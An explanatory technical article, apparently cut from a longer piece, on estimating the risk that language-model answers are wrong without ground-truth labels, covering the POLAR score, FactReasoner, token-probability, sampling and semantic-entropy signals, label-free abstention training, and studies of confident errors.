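Detecting a language model's errors adds another difficulty because the model is itself one of the sources. Giving it a low weight makes the combined answer noisy, but with a high weight the combined answer nearly always matches the model's and so reveals few of its errors. Zhao and colleagues call this the weighting dilemma.

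### How the POLAR score works

The Pareto optimal learning assessed risk (POLAR) score is a risk indicator function designed to avoid this dilemma. Zhao and colleagues at Microsoft first posted the method in 2023 and published it at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Both versions separate "unsure" responses from wrong answers, so both are about confident errors, which the early version calls hallucinations.

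The method has four steps:

1. Collect the model's answers to a set of unlabelled inputs, mapping each reply to one of K possible answers.
2. Run every supervision source on the same inputs and record the answers suggested by those that fire.
3. Train a small network h, which reads an input and returns a probability for each of the K answers, to fit the model's answers and the sources' suggestions together.
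4. For a new input x with model answer A, compute the risk r(x, A) = 1 − h(x)[A], where h(x)[A] is the probability that h gives to A.

Training uses the cross-entropy loss. If a source gives answer c, its loss is −log h(x)[c], which is zero when h gives c probability 1 and grows as that probability falls. A source that gives no answer adds no loss. The language model counts as source 0 and always gives an answer.

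Suppose GPT-4 answers "yes" to a CDR question, a phrase rule also gives "yes" and the database gives "no". If h currently assigns "yes" a probability of 0.7, the losses are 0.36 each for GPT-4 and the phrase rule, and 1.20 for the database. An aggregator G combines these three losses into one number, and the training algorithm adjusts h to reduce the average of G over all inputs.

At scoring time, h takes only the text of the new input. If a database entry contradicts the model's answer to that question, the score reflects this only if h learned to predict the contradiction from similar training inputs. This lets the method score inputs on which no source gives a verdict, but it can also discard the most relevant evidence. Someone who has the sources should also look at their verdicts on the input.

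### Pareto optimality and the four aggregators

A single network h usually can't fit every source perfectly, because the sources, which include the language model, contradict one another. A network is Pareto optimal if no other network of the same type fits one source better without fitting another worse, where fit is measured by average loss over inputs.

Many networks can satisfy this definition, and the aggregator determines which one training finds. Zhao and colleagues try four aggregators. The linear aggregator adds the losses. The quadratic one squares their sum, which gives inputs with strong disagreement more weight in training. The Euclidean one takes the square root of the sum of their squares, and the Chebyshev one keeps only the largest loss, which comes from the source that h fits worst on that input. For the CDR question above, the four give 1.92, 3.68, 1.31 and 1.20, respectively.

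### Why a good fit can give the wrong risk

Take 100 inputs that h cannot tell apart, with two possible answers, A and B. The model answers A on all of them. One source fires on 60, suggesting A on 30 and B on 30. Since h cannot tell the inputs apart, it must give A the same probability p on all 100. With the linear aggregator, the total loss is

−(100 + 30) log p − 30 log(1 − p),

which is smallest at p = 130/160, or 81%. The risk is therefore about 19%.

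Suppose the source is always right and the 40 inputs on which it does not fire are no different from the others. Then the true error rate is 50%, and the network has underestimated the risk by 31 percentage points even though it fitted its sources as well as it could.

In general, the linear aggregator makes h reproduce the share of votes for each answer, pooled over the inputs that h treats alike. The model votes on every input, always for its own answer, and this lowers the estimated risk. The other aggregators narrow the gap in this example but do not close it:

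| Aggregator | Probability of A | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.81 | 19% |
| Euclidean | 0.75 | 25% |
| Chebyshev | 0.70 | 30% |
| Quadratic | 0.69 | 31% |

Raising p from 0.5 to 1 always improves the fit to the model and worsens the fit to the source, so every value in that range is Pareto optimal. Pareto optimality therefore does not help to choose between these values. The corresponding risk falls from 50% at p = 0.5 to zero at p = 1.

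A less accurate source can give a better estimate. Suppose the model is wrong on 15% of a set of yes/no questions, and one source answers all of them and makes its mistakes independently of the model's. With the linear aggregator, the mean risk is half the rate at which the source disagrees with the model. A perfect source disagrees on 15% of questions, so the mean risk is 7.5%. A source that is right 80% of the time disagrees on 29%, because it also disagrees with some correct answers, and the mean risk is 14.5%. At 70% accuracy, the mean risk is 18%. The estimate at 80% is nearly correct only because the source's mistakes happen to offset the weight of the model's own vote.

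The POLAR score is calibrated only if h(x) matches the true probabilities of the answers given the input, and fitting h to fallible sources doesn't ensure this. Zhao and colleagues don't assume that the sources are independent, which is an advantage over much of weak supervision. They make the weaker assumption that each source beats a random guess. The source in the 100-input example satisfies this assumption as well as any source could, and the estimate is still wrong.

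### What Theorem 1 proves

Zhao and colleagues' Theorem 1 concerns aggregators that are convex and strictly increase whenever any one loss increases. The linear, quadratic and Euclidean aggregators qualify, but the Chebyshev aggregator does not because it depends only on the largest loss.

The proof first considers the average loss u_j of each source and shows that any h that minimises G(u_0, …, u_m) is Pareto optimal. If some other network fitted one source better and none worse, its value of G would be smaller, which contradicts the minimum. But the training minimises a different quantity, the average of G over inputs. By Jensen's inequality, for a convex G,

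G(E[ℓ_0], …, E[ℓ_m]) ≤ E[G(ℓ_0, …, ℓ_m)],

so training lowers an upper bound on the quantity that the first part of the proof needs.

For the linear aggregator, the two sides are equal and an exact minimiser is Pareto optimal. For the other two aggregators, a network that minimises the right side may not minimise the left. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee how close their solution is to a Pareto optimum. The theorem also assumes the minimum is reached, but training a neural network by gradient descent may stop somewhere else.

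The theorem's proof uses neither the true answer Y nor the assumption that sources beat random guessing, so it holds even for sources that are always wrong. The theorem is about compromise between sources and implies nothing about calibration.

### Whether duplicating a source matters

Zhao and colleagues also state that duplicating a source any number of times does not affect a Pareto optimal h. This is true of the set of Pareto optimal networks, because a copy has the same loss as the original. A network that improves on one improves on the other, so the same networks remain optimal.

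Training can still select a different network from the set. In the 100-input example, adding one copy of the source gives 160 votes for A and 60 for B, and the linear aggregator's risk rises from 19% to 27%. With ten copies of the source in all, the risk is 43%. Adding a copy of the language model instead lowers the risk from 19% to 12%. Duplicating the source happens to help here because the source is always right, but copies of a poor source would have just as much influence.

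The remedy in the paper's appendix is to weight the sources using their residuals, the part of each source's suggestions that a first version of h does not explain. Minimum-variance weighting gives less weight to sources whose residuals are correlated. If two near-copies have residuals with a correlation of 0.9 and a third source's residuals are uncorrelated with both, the near-copies get weights of 0.26 each and the third source gets 0.49, whereas equal weighting would give each source 0.33.

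The appendix also describes a maximal-eigenvalue scheme that does the reverse, favouring sources whose residuals agree, because independent sources that agree where h fits them badly are probably right. In the example, it would give the third source a small minimum weight and the two near-copies the rest. Choosing between the schemes therefore requires knowing why the sources agree, which can't be determined from their agreement alone. Zhao and colleagues use equal weights in their main experiments and recommend checking the choice on a labelled validation set where one exists.

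### Experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Zhao and colleagues tested the POLAR score on CDR, ChemProt, SemEval and SMS with GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and text-davinci-003, all now long out of date. They fitted h to the training inputs and used labels only to measure calibration on the test inputs. They used the quadratic aggregator, and h was either BERT, a small pretrained language network, or a biomedical version of BERT.

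They compared the result with three other ways of combining the same sources: Snorkel, a majority vote, and WeaSEL, which trains a neural network to weight the sources differently for each input. The table gives the ECE for GPT-4.

| Dataset | POLAR | Snorkel | WeaSEL | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDR | 0.043 | 0.167 | 0.146 | 0.145 |
| ChemProt | 0.035 | 0.182 | 0.278 | 0.233 |
| SemEval | 0.079 | 0.068 | 0.612 | 0.115 |
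| SMS | 0.014 | 0.244 | 0.409 | 0.588 |

The POLAR score had the lowest ECE in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4 on SemEval, where Snorkel's ECE was 0.011 lower. SemEval's rules are almost always right, which suits Snorkel because it learns how much to trust each source. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Snorkel did worse than POLAR on SemEval for both other models. With 692 test inputs, the difference could also be due to chance.

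The low ECE on SMS is weak evidence that the risk estimates are good. GPT-4's F1 score, which combines the share of spam messages it caught with the share of its spam verdicts that were right, was 99%. If about 1% of its answers were wrong, giving every message a risk of zero would produce an ECE of about 0.01. ChemProt is a more demanding test, since GPT-4's F1 score there was only 42%.

When Zhao and colleagues removed the outside sources on ChemProt and trained h on GPT-4's answers alone, the ECE rose from 0.035 to 0.216. Without sources, h can only learn to imitate the language model, so its uncertainty reflects how hard the model's answers are to imitate.

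The network's advantage over majority voting may come from averaging over many similar inputs, which gives smoother probabilities. Typically only one or two rules fire on an input, so a vote can produce only a few coarse values, such as 0, 1/3 or 1/2. Repeatedly asking GPT-3.5-turbo the same CDR question and measuring how often its answers differed did far worse than POLAR, with an ECE of 0.447 against 0.046.

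Besides their use in the final measurement, labels may have influenced these results through the tuning of settings and, more importantly, through the choice of network and aggregator. The team reports in the paper's appendix that it tuned the learning rate and other settings on a separate development set, but does not specify whether it used that set's labels. The table shows the ECE for each choice of network and aggregator, averaged over the three models and four datasets.

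| Network | Linear | Quadratic | Euclidean | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.063 | 0.046 | 0.055 | 0.071 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 0.056 | 0.097 | 0.069 | 0.078 |
| Logistic regression | 0.064 | 0.107 | 0.077 | 0.095 |

The main results use BERT with the quadratic aggregator, the best of the twelve combinations. Someone without labels could not have known this, and might have picked a combination with twice the ECE. Even the worst combination's average ECE, 0.107, is lower than most of the other methods' results for GPT-4.

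Zhao and colleagues write that the Chebyshev aggregator consistently underperforms and that this supports Theorem 1, which covers the quadratic aggregator but not Chebyshev. Chebyshev has the highest ECE with BERT, but the quadratic aggregator has a higher ECE than Chebyshev with the two simpler networks. Chebyshev ranks last for all three networks only on R², their measure of how closely error rates follow the scores. The experiments show that the method can work well, but they are weak evidence that Theorem 1 explains why.

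### Asking the model again when the risk is high

A risk score can also help decide which answers a model should be asked to reconsider. On CDR, Zhao and colleagues first followed up all of GPT-4's answers, regardless of score. In one version, they only asked GPT-4 whether it was sure and invited it to give a new answer or restate the old one. In the other, they also gave it the suggestions of the sources that had fired, with a description of each. Following up lowered the error rate for answers with a POLAR score above about 0.5. For lower-scoring answers it raised the error rate slightly, because GPT-4 abandoned more correct answers than wrong ones.

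They then sent a follow-up only when the score exceeded 0.5. This improved GPT-4's performance, especially when the follow-up included the sources' suggestions. With those suggestions, GPT-4 did better on CDR than the leading model trained with labels specifically for the task. The comparison is probably a little optimistic, because they could see the useful range of scores only on a curve drawn with labels, and they tested the 0.5 threshold on the same dataset.

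The revised answers also need a new risk estimate, because once the model has read the database's suggestions, its agreement with the database is no longer independent evidence that the answer is right.

### Choosing sources and handling inputs where none fires

A useful source answers the same question as the model. The CDR question is about what a passage states, but the toxicology database records what is known about a chemical in general. A correct database entry can therefore give the wrong answer for the passage, for example when the abstract reports that researchers looked for an effect and did not find it.

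The sources should also be able to contradict every answer the model might give. If all the rules for a spam filter suggest "spam", none can contradict the model when it wrongly calls a genuine message spam. The only possible sign of the error is that no rule fires, which adds nothing to the loss. Counting how often each source suggests each answer will show whether the sources have this problem, without any labels.

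Some overlap between sources is also useful, because comparing two sources can reveal mistakes only where both give an answer. In the SMS dataset, an average rule conflicts with another rule on 0.01% of messages, so these conflicts provide almost no evidence about which rules are bad.

Language models can now write the rules, but this can require ground-truth labels again and produce rules that share the model's mistakes. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) describes prompting a model with a few sentences, their ground-truth labels and templates for keyword rules. Some of the resulting rules assigned wrong labels. The paper also reports that GPT-4o labelled ChemProt poorly when prompted directly, perhaps because of the specialised vocabulary. Rules written by such a model may repeat its mistakes, and would then confirm the errors they were supposed to catch.

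Older rules can depend on labels as well. Zhang and colleagues report that, for the Census dataset in *WRENCH*, which is not one of the four used to test POLAR, researchers extracted the rules automatically from 16,000 labelled records that stood in for human knowledge. An estimate built on such rules depends on those old labels, even though it uses none for the new inputs. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) say in *Stronger Than You Think* that the practical value of weak supervision is hard to benchmark, partly because its results depend on many choices, including the rules, the method of combining them and the final model.

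When no source votes on an input, the model's own answer is the only vote for it in the training data. In the 100-input example, suppose h can distinguish the 40 uncovered inputs from the rest. With the linear aggregator, h then assigns a risk of zero to those 40, even though the least is known about them, and a risk of 25% to the other 60. The overall estimate falls to 15%.

Similarity between covered and uncovered inputs protects against this. If h treats them alike, what it learns from the covered ones carries over to the rest. But rules often fire because an input has some obvious feature, such as a keyword, and the uncovered inputs may be harder for the model as well. It is therefore better to report the risk separately for inputs with and without a source, and to treat the second figure as an extrapolation. If most inputs are uncovered, as in SMS, the extrapolation makes up most of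 the estimate.

### Checking open-ended answers against retrieved text

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the POLAR score covers only questions with a concrete answer. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) estimates risk for long responses by using a language model to split each one into short claims that are either true or false, and to rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone. The system then retrieves passages from Wikipedia or Google Search for each claim, and a relation model classifies each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or unrelated to it.

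The final step computes the probability that the claim is true. Each claim starts at 0.5 and each passage has an assumed 0.99 probability of being true. In the paper's example, one passage supports a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. The calculation adds up the cases in which each passage is true or false:

- If the claim is true, the supporting passage contributes a factor of 0.8 and the contradicting one a factor of 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.108. The product is 0.086.
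- If the claim is false, the factors are 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.206 and 0.9. The product is 0.185.

The probability that the claim is true is 0.086/(0.086 + 0.185), or 32%, so the claim's risk is 68%. A third passage that contradicts the second one raises the probability to 59%, because the evidence against the claim is now in doubt.

Marinescu and colleagues tested this on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, in which human annotators had marked 62% of the claims as supported. With Llama-3.1-70B as the relation model, a version of FactReasoner that compares every claim with all the retrieved passages classified 60% of the claims as supported. FactScore, an earlier method that asks a language model for a verdict on each claim, classified 59% as supported. But FactReasoner was better at identifying which claims were supported, with an F1 score of 0.83 against 0.73. Its estimate for a single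 biography was off by 11 percentage points on average, compared with 16 for FactScore.

The estimate depends heavily on the relation model. When a smaller BERT-type network replaced Llama, the share of supported claims fell from 60% to 32%. These measures also test verdicts based on whether the probability exceeds 0.5, so they do not show whether the probabilities are calibrated.

Missing evidence affects FactReasoner's estimate in the opposite way to the POLAR score. A claim with no relevant passage keeps its starting probability of 0.5, while an uncovered input in POLAR tends towards the model's own answer and a low risk. Neither value comes from evidence about the claim. On 200 questions from Reddit's AskHistorians forum, FactReasoner with Llama-3.1-70B as the relation model found 45% of the claims supported when it searched Wikipedia and 76% when it searched Google, although the responses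 were identical. Only about one claim per response was contradicted with either source, but the number of undecided claims fell from about ten per response with Wikipedia to three with Google. Counting unsupported claims as errors would give an error rate of 55% with Wikipedia and 24% with Google. If each undecided claim counted as half an error, undecided claims would still contribute about 23 percentage points to the Wikipedia error rate.

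Repeated evidence can also inflate the estimate. One passage that supports a claim with probability 0.8 raises the claim's probability to about 80%. Two such passages raise it to 94%, even if one is copied from the other. Marinescu and colleagues remove duplicated passages, but a reworded copy could survive. The fullest version of their method also models relations between passages, but this hardly helps. If it links the two passages as equivalent with probability 0.9, the result is still 94%, because the link makes the passages true or false together but the method still counts their support twice.

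*FactCorrector* (2026) builds on FactReasoner's probabilities to correct long responses. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) computes a confidence score from the model's own certainty and consistency before any retrieval, then uses the score to decide whether to answer a fact-checking question directly or search for evidence. Across three datasets, the score had a lower ECE than the model's verbalized confidence. Retrieval improves the verdicts in this system, but the probability of error still comes from the model itself.

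Sources can also vote on whether an open-ended answer is right, as judge models do, instead of suggesting their own. *SALUS* (2026) does this for database queries, where the number of possible answers is unlimited. It looks for mistakes in a benchmark's human-written reference queries, but the same method could be applied to a model's queries. Several kinds of sources cast noisy votes on each query. A weak-supervision model then estimates the sources' accuracies from their agreement and returns a probability that the query is correct. In a test on 298 tasks with verified labels, removing any one kind of source lowered the F1 score for finding mistakes, by up to 0.044.

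*SALUS* reports an average correlation of only 0.081 between votes from different kinds of sources and presents this as support for its design. The low correlation suggests that the sources don't duplicate one another. But accurate sources should correlate somewhat, because their votes all depend on the truth. If half the queries were wrong, two sources that were each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would have a correlation of 0.36. The low figure may therefore also mean that many of the votes carry little information, although it could be partly because wrong queries are rare.

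Combining this kind of vote with POLAR's training would require leaving out the language model's vote. The two possible answers would be "right" and "wrong", and the model would in effect vote "right" on everything it answered, just as it chose A on all 100 inputs in the earlier example. Leaving out its vote would give the correct 50% in that example, because the source is perfect. With a source that is right 80% of the time and a true error rate of 15%, it would give 29%, so the estimate would still need a correction for the source's mistakes.

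## Estimating risk from the model's own confidence

Where no database or rule covers a question, the model's own behaviour may still show how reliable its answer is. The model may have given the answer a low probability, answer differently when asked again, or reject the answer when asked to check it. Risk estimates based on these signs need no ground-truth labels, but they depend on the model being less certain when it is wrong than when it is right.

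### Probability of the answer's tokens

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. For an answer made of tokens t_1, …, t_m, the mean log-probability is

s = (1/m) Σ log p(t_i | question, t_1, …, t_(i−1)).

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, then s = −0.34, and e^s = 0.71 is their geometric mean. Multiplying the three gives 0.36, the probability of the whole string, but this product shrinks with every additional token, so it makes long answers look doubtful. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, point out that these scores require no extra computation from the model, because it has already computed the probabilities. However, many commercial interfaces do not return these probabilities.

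Averaging token probabilities can hide the model's low confidence in the token that determines whether the answer is correct. Suppose a ten-token answer contains a one-token name with probability 0.3 and nine routine tokens with probability 0.99 each. The geometric mean is 0.88, even though the answer's correctness depends on the name. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025) uses only the first token of the actual answer, because later tokens often had high probabilities whether or not the answer was correct.

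The probability also applies to only one particular wording. A model that is equally likely to write "Paris" or "The capital is Paris" splits its probability between the two, so a low score can just mean that the same answer can be phrased in several ways.

### Agreement among repeated samples

A model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so asking the same question again can produce a different answer. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. The exact match rate is the share of new answers identical to the original. If four of five match, the rate is 0.8.

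Exact matching counts a rewording as a disagreement. A more lenient version uses a natural language inference model, a small network that classifies one text as entailing, contradicting or being neutral towards another. The model estimates the probability that each new answer contradicts the original, and the method subtracts the average of these probabilities from 1.

Sampling works with any model that returns text, but ten extra samples take about ten times as much compute as the original answer. The result also depends on the temperature. At zero, every sample is normally the same, so every answer looks certain.

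### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how widely a set of samples spreads over different meanings. The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw several answers to the same question.
2. Group them by meaning, putting two answers together if an inference model finds that each entails the other.
3. Compute the entropy −Σ P(C) log P(C), where P(C) is the share of answers in group C.

Suppose ten samples fall into three meanings with 7, 2 and 1 answers. The entropy is

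−(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, there is one group with P(C) = 1, and the entropy is 0. Ten identical right answers also give 0.

The entropy of ten samples can be 0 even when the model puts some probability on a second answer. If it gives that answer 5% of the time, all ten samples will miss it with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

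Published values of semantic entropy are not always comparable. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* defines it as the average of −log P(C) over the groups, without weighting them by size. For the shares above, this gives 1.42 instead of 0.80.

### Asking the model to judge its own answer

The fourth signal comes from showing the model the question with its answer and asking whether the answer is true. In one version that Bouchard and Chauhan describe, the model replies "incorrect", "uncertain" or "correct", which count as 0, 0.5 and 1. Another version, known as P(True), uses the probability the model assigns to the answer being true. The model can also state its confidence as a percentage alongside its original answer, with no second query.

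The confidence percentages that models state tend to be too high. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, asked models from several families for a best guess and a confidence score on about 5,000 questions from the trivia set TriviaQA and 4,300 from SimpleQA. The models consistently gave high scores to their wrong answers. When they declined to answer, the scores were almost always near zero, so they added little information beyond the refusal itself.

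| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | Token probabilities | None |
| Agreement among samples | Text | One full answer per sample, plus comparisons |
| Semantic entropy | Text | One full answer per sample, plus up to 90 inference checks for ten samples |
| Self-judgement | Text, or token probabilities for a finer score | One short query |

### Why these scores are not probabilities of error

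With ten samples, the entropy can range from 0 to log 10, or 2.30, so an entropy of 0.80 doesn't mean an 80% chance of error. Bouchard and Chauhan rescale it to a confidence between 0 and 1 by dividing by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1. The 7–2–1 example then scores 0.65, but this isn't the probability that the answer is right, because the rescaling uses no information about how often answers with that entropy are correct.

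The entropy also does not depend on which answer the user received. For a 7–2–1 split, it is 0.80 whether that answer came from the group of seven or was the single outlier. It can even rank questions in the wrong order. Samples that split 5–5 between two meanings have a lower entropy, 0.69, although their most common answer has less support.

Measured calibration is correspondingly poor. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Srey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested raw scores on TriviaQA, SciQ's science questions, and PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and things. The table gives the lowest and highest results over these datasets for Qwen-3-4B, Ministral-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Perplexity is e^(−s), so it ranks answers exactly as the mean log-probability does.

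| Signal | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.30–0.83 | 0.29–0.80 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.37–0.61 | 0.35–0.80 |
| P(True) | 0.48–0.84 | 0.05–0.66 |
| Stated confidence | 0.48–0.88 | 0.21–0.63 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong answers tended to look more certain than right ones. Semantic entropy scored below 0.5 in six of the nine combinations, a result so weak that it may partly reflect how the team drew and grouped the samples. Perplexity's AUROC ranged from 0.30 for Qwen on PopQA to 0.83 for Ministral on the same dataset. No signal was best in every combination, and choosing the best one for each would have required labels.

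Srey and colleagues explain this instability with a bound. Let C record whether an answer is correct, p_c the share of correct answers, and I(C, S) the mutual information between C and a score S, meaning how much the score reveals about correctness. Then

|AUROC − 1/2| ≤ √( I(C, S) / (2 p_c (1 − p_c)) ).

If 85% of answers are right and the score carries 0.001 nats of information about correctness, the AUROC must lie between 0.44 and 0.56. A further proof shows that the entropy of the token probabilities can carry arbitrarily little information about correctness. It constructs a model that chooses between a right and a wrong response. The two responses differ at one decisive point and otherwise consist of equally routine tokens, so they have the same entropy. Such a model is possible, but the proof does not show how often real models behave like it.

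To address this, they fit a curve from scores to correctness on labelled answers. Bouchard and Chauhan also need labels to combine several signals into a weighted average, because they tune the weights on graded responses. Turning raw signals into calibrated probabilities without labels needs further assumptions.

### Training a model to abstain without labels

Even an uncalibrated score can be useful if it only has to separate doubtful questions from the rest. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, August 2026) used the mean log-probability to teach models to say "I'm not sure". The study covers six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

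The original model answers every training question, and the method ranks the questions by the mean log-probability of those answers. The training target is "I'm not sure" for the lowest-ranked share and the model's own answer for the rest. The team then fine-tunes the model on these targets with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The training uses no correctness labels. For comparison, a second version of each model learns to abstain on the questions that the original model got wrong, which requires knowing the correct answers.

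The test set had 300 questions from TriviaQA and 400 from PopQA, and no entity appeared in both the training and test questions. In the table, the AUROC is for the original model's confidence signal, and the last column is the label-free model's error rate per question.

| Model | AUROC | Error rate, untrained | Error rate, trained with labels | Error rate, label-free | Coverage, label-free | Wrong, per question |
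|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.778 | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.821 | 59.4% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.858 | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.755 | 75.9% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.778 | 66.0% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.725 | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% | 3.4% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the confident-error rate fell from 44.5% to 16.4%, close to the 14.9% of the version trained with labels. Asaria and colleagues detected no difference between the two versions for any model, but they note that this does not prove the methods are equally good. The test was not very sensitive. At 38% coverage, Llama-3.1-8B gave about 266 answers, so the 95% confidence interval around 16.4% runs from roughly 12% to 21%. The researchers also trained each version only once.

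A control run supports their view that the gain comes from abstaining. When they trained models harder on the low-confidence questions instead of replacing the answers with "I'm not sure", the error rate did not change.

Much of the improvement comes with a loss of correct answers. Assuming the untrained Llama-3.1-8B answered every question, it got about 389 right and 311 wrong. The trained model got about 222 right and 44 wrong, so it avoided about 267 errors and lost about 167 correct answers, or 1.6 errors avoided per correct answer lost. The paper reports a ratio of about 7 to 1 without naming a model or threshold, and no row of its table gives a ratio close to that.

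The team set the label-free model's threshold so that its coverage approximately matched that of the model trained with labels, which limits the claim that the method needs no labels. Matching coverage makes the comparison fair, but the confidence signal alone could not have determined the 38% coverage. Someone without labels would have had to choose a coverage without knowing the resulting error rate.

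The other limit is that measuring the 16.4% error rate required reference answers, which a judge model, Gemma-2-27B, used to grade the model's answers. The training lowered the error rate but did not provide an estimate of it. The true rate may also be higher, since judge models tend to accept mistakes that they would have made themselves.

### Wrong answers too confident to flag

Asaria and colleagues report that the model answered 39% of items wrongly, and that most of these errors, 36% of all items, had confidence too high for the signal to flag. They describe this as the method's main limit because the training keeps such answers as targets, so the model learns to repeat them.

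The 36% must come from a much more permissive threshold than those in the table, where at most 7.3% of all questions ended in a wrong answer. The paper doesn't specify this threshold. Whether an error is "too confident to flag" therefore depends on the threshold chosen. A stricter one withholds many of these errors, but also many correct answers, as the low coverage in the table shows.

The signal also gives little information about why an error occurs. Errors were two to three times as common for the least popular quarter of entities as for the most popular quarter. Llama-3.1-8B was wrong on 89% of questions about the least popular quarter and 32% of those about the most popular. Abstaining on obscure entities lowers the error rate but doesn't prevent the errors on well-known ones.

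The AUROCs in this study are also higher than some of those above. Qwen3-4B reached 0.778 on the mixture of TriviaQA and PopQA, while Srey and colleagues found 0.74 on TriviaQA and 0.30 on PopQA for the same model with an equivalent score. Different prompts or grading may explain part of the gap. Mixing an easy dataset with a hard one can also raise the AUROC, because a score that only distinguishes the two datasets will still separate many wrong answers from correct ones.

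### High certainty despite a known answer

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* and a follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), look for errors that a model makes with high certainty on questions it can answer correctly. A case has to pass three checks:

1. The model answers the plain question correctly six times out of six, once with the most likely tokens and five times with random sampling at a temperature of 0.5.
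2. It gives a wrong answer when the same question follows a different introduction.
3. Its certainty in the wrong answer exceeds a threshold.

In the first study, the introduction was either a child's request for help with a school project or a story about two students, written with deliberate spelling mistakes. *HACK* also used more natural introductions, such as a request for accurate answers. These introductions turned between 3.7% and 13.9% of the reliably correct answers into errors, depending on the model, dataset and introduction.

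Both studies measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. They set each certainty threshold to minimise the number of wrong answers above it plus right answers below it. This requires knowing which answers are right, so which errors count as "certain" depends on ground-truth labels. The researchers used equal numbers of right and wrong answers when setting the threshold, which made it stricter, so fewer errors counted as certain.

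The studies tested 7- to 9-billion-parameter versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues found that 10% to 40% of the errors made despite knowledge had certainty above the threshold. In *HACK*, the range was 9% to 43%. Certainty in errors was about the same for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma as for the smaller version.

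Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a raw model into an assistant, made the model's certainty less informative. With the child's introduction, about 20% of the original Mistral's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had one of at least 0.9.

These percentages are shares of the errors on questions the model could have answered correctly, not of all errors. The original Mistral passed the six-out-of-six test on 31% of Natural Questions. A natural introduction turned about 9% of those correct answers into errors, and about 40% of those errors had a high first-token probability, which comes to roughly 1% of all questions. The model failed all six attempts on another 64% of the questions. Those errors can also be certain, but both studies deliberately exclude them. The overall share of confident errors with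 high certainty could therefore be much larger or smaller than 9% to 43%.

Some of the answers counted as certain errors may also be correct. The first study lists six examples, one for each model. In one, the model answered a question about the number of species in an area with "species richness", which is the standard term, but the expected answer was "biodiversity". In another, the model named Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*, where the expected answer was June Lockhart. Both actresses played the part, in different versions of the series. Other examples are clear mistakes. The instruction-tuned Mistral, for instance, named J. K. Rowling as the publisher of a Harry Potter book, with a probability of 0.99 and a semantic entropy near zero.

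The researchers removed synonyms and close matches, which made up 10% to 45% of the apparent errors, but this could not remove valid answers that looked quite different. Those answers would be concentrated among the high-certainty "errors", because models tend to be more certain of correct answers.

The high-certainty errors do not seem to be due to chance. For the instruction-tuned Mistral on TriviaQA, 36% of the questions that produced a high-certainty error with at least one of the two introductions did so with both, compared with 8% for randomly chosen errors. Mitigation methods that withhold low-certainty answers missed many of these errors, and the method based on sampling did worst. In *HACK*, classifiers trained on the model's internal activations caught more of them, but training the classifiers requires labelled examples and access to those activations.

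### What papers on hallucination have measured

Detection methods can also look better than they are if the errors used to test them include replies that already express doubt. In October 2026, Kim, Gal and colleagues published an audit of 91 papers about text from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, all with "hallucination" in the title. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Another 40% counted any factual error, 21% counted departures from a source text, and 4% counted inconsistencies within a response. Only 23% treated detecting hallucinations and estimating uncertainty as different tasks. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought the two tasks should be kept separate, but only four reported separating them in their own work.

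The paper proposes a re-elicitation test, which asks the same question again in other forms to see whether the model can get it right. The variants include paraphrases without hints, different instructions and different sampling settings. If the original response is not correct, the question gets one of three labels:

- **Semantic illusion:** at least one variant produces the correct answer.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no variant produces the correct answer, but at least one response expresses uncertainty.
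- **Confabulation:** every response is wrong and none expresses uncertainty.

The first and third categories count as hallucinations. Labels based on ten paraphrases agreed well with those based on the full set of 30 (Cohen's kappa of about 0.8). Using more variants can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion, but never the reverse.

One correctly answered paraphrase is weak evidence that the model has the knowledge. For the typical semantic illusion, Gemma 3 12B answered only 17% of paraphrases correctly, and Llama 3.1 8B only 13%. Some of these correct answers could be guesses. If each guess has a 5% chance of being right, 30 independent guesses will include at least one correct answer 79% of the time.

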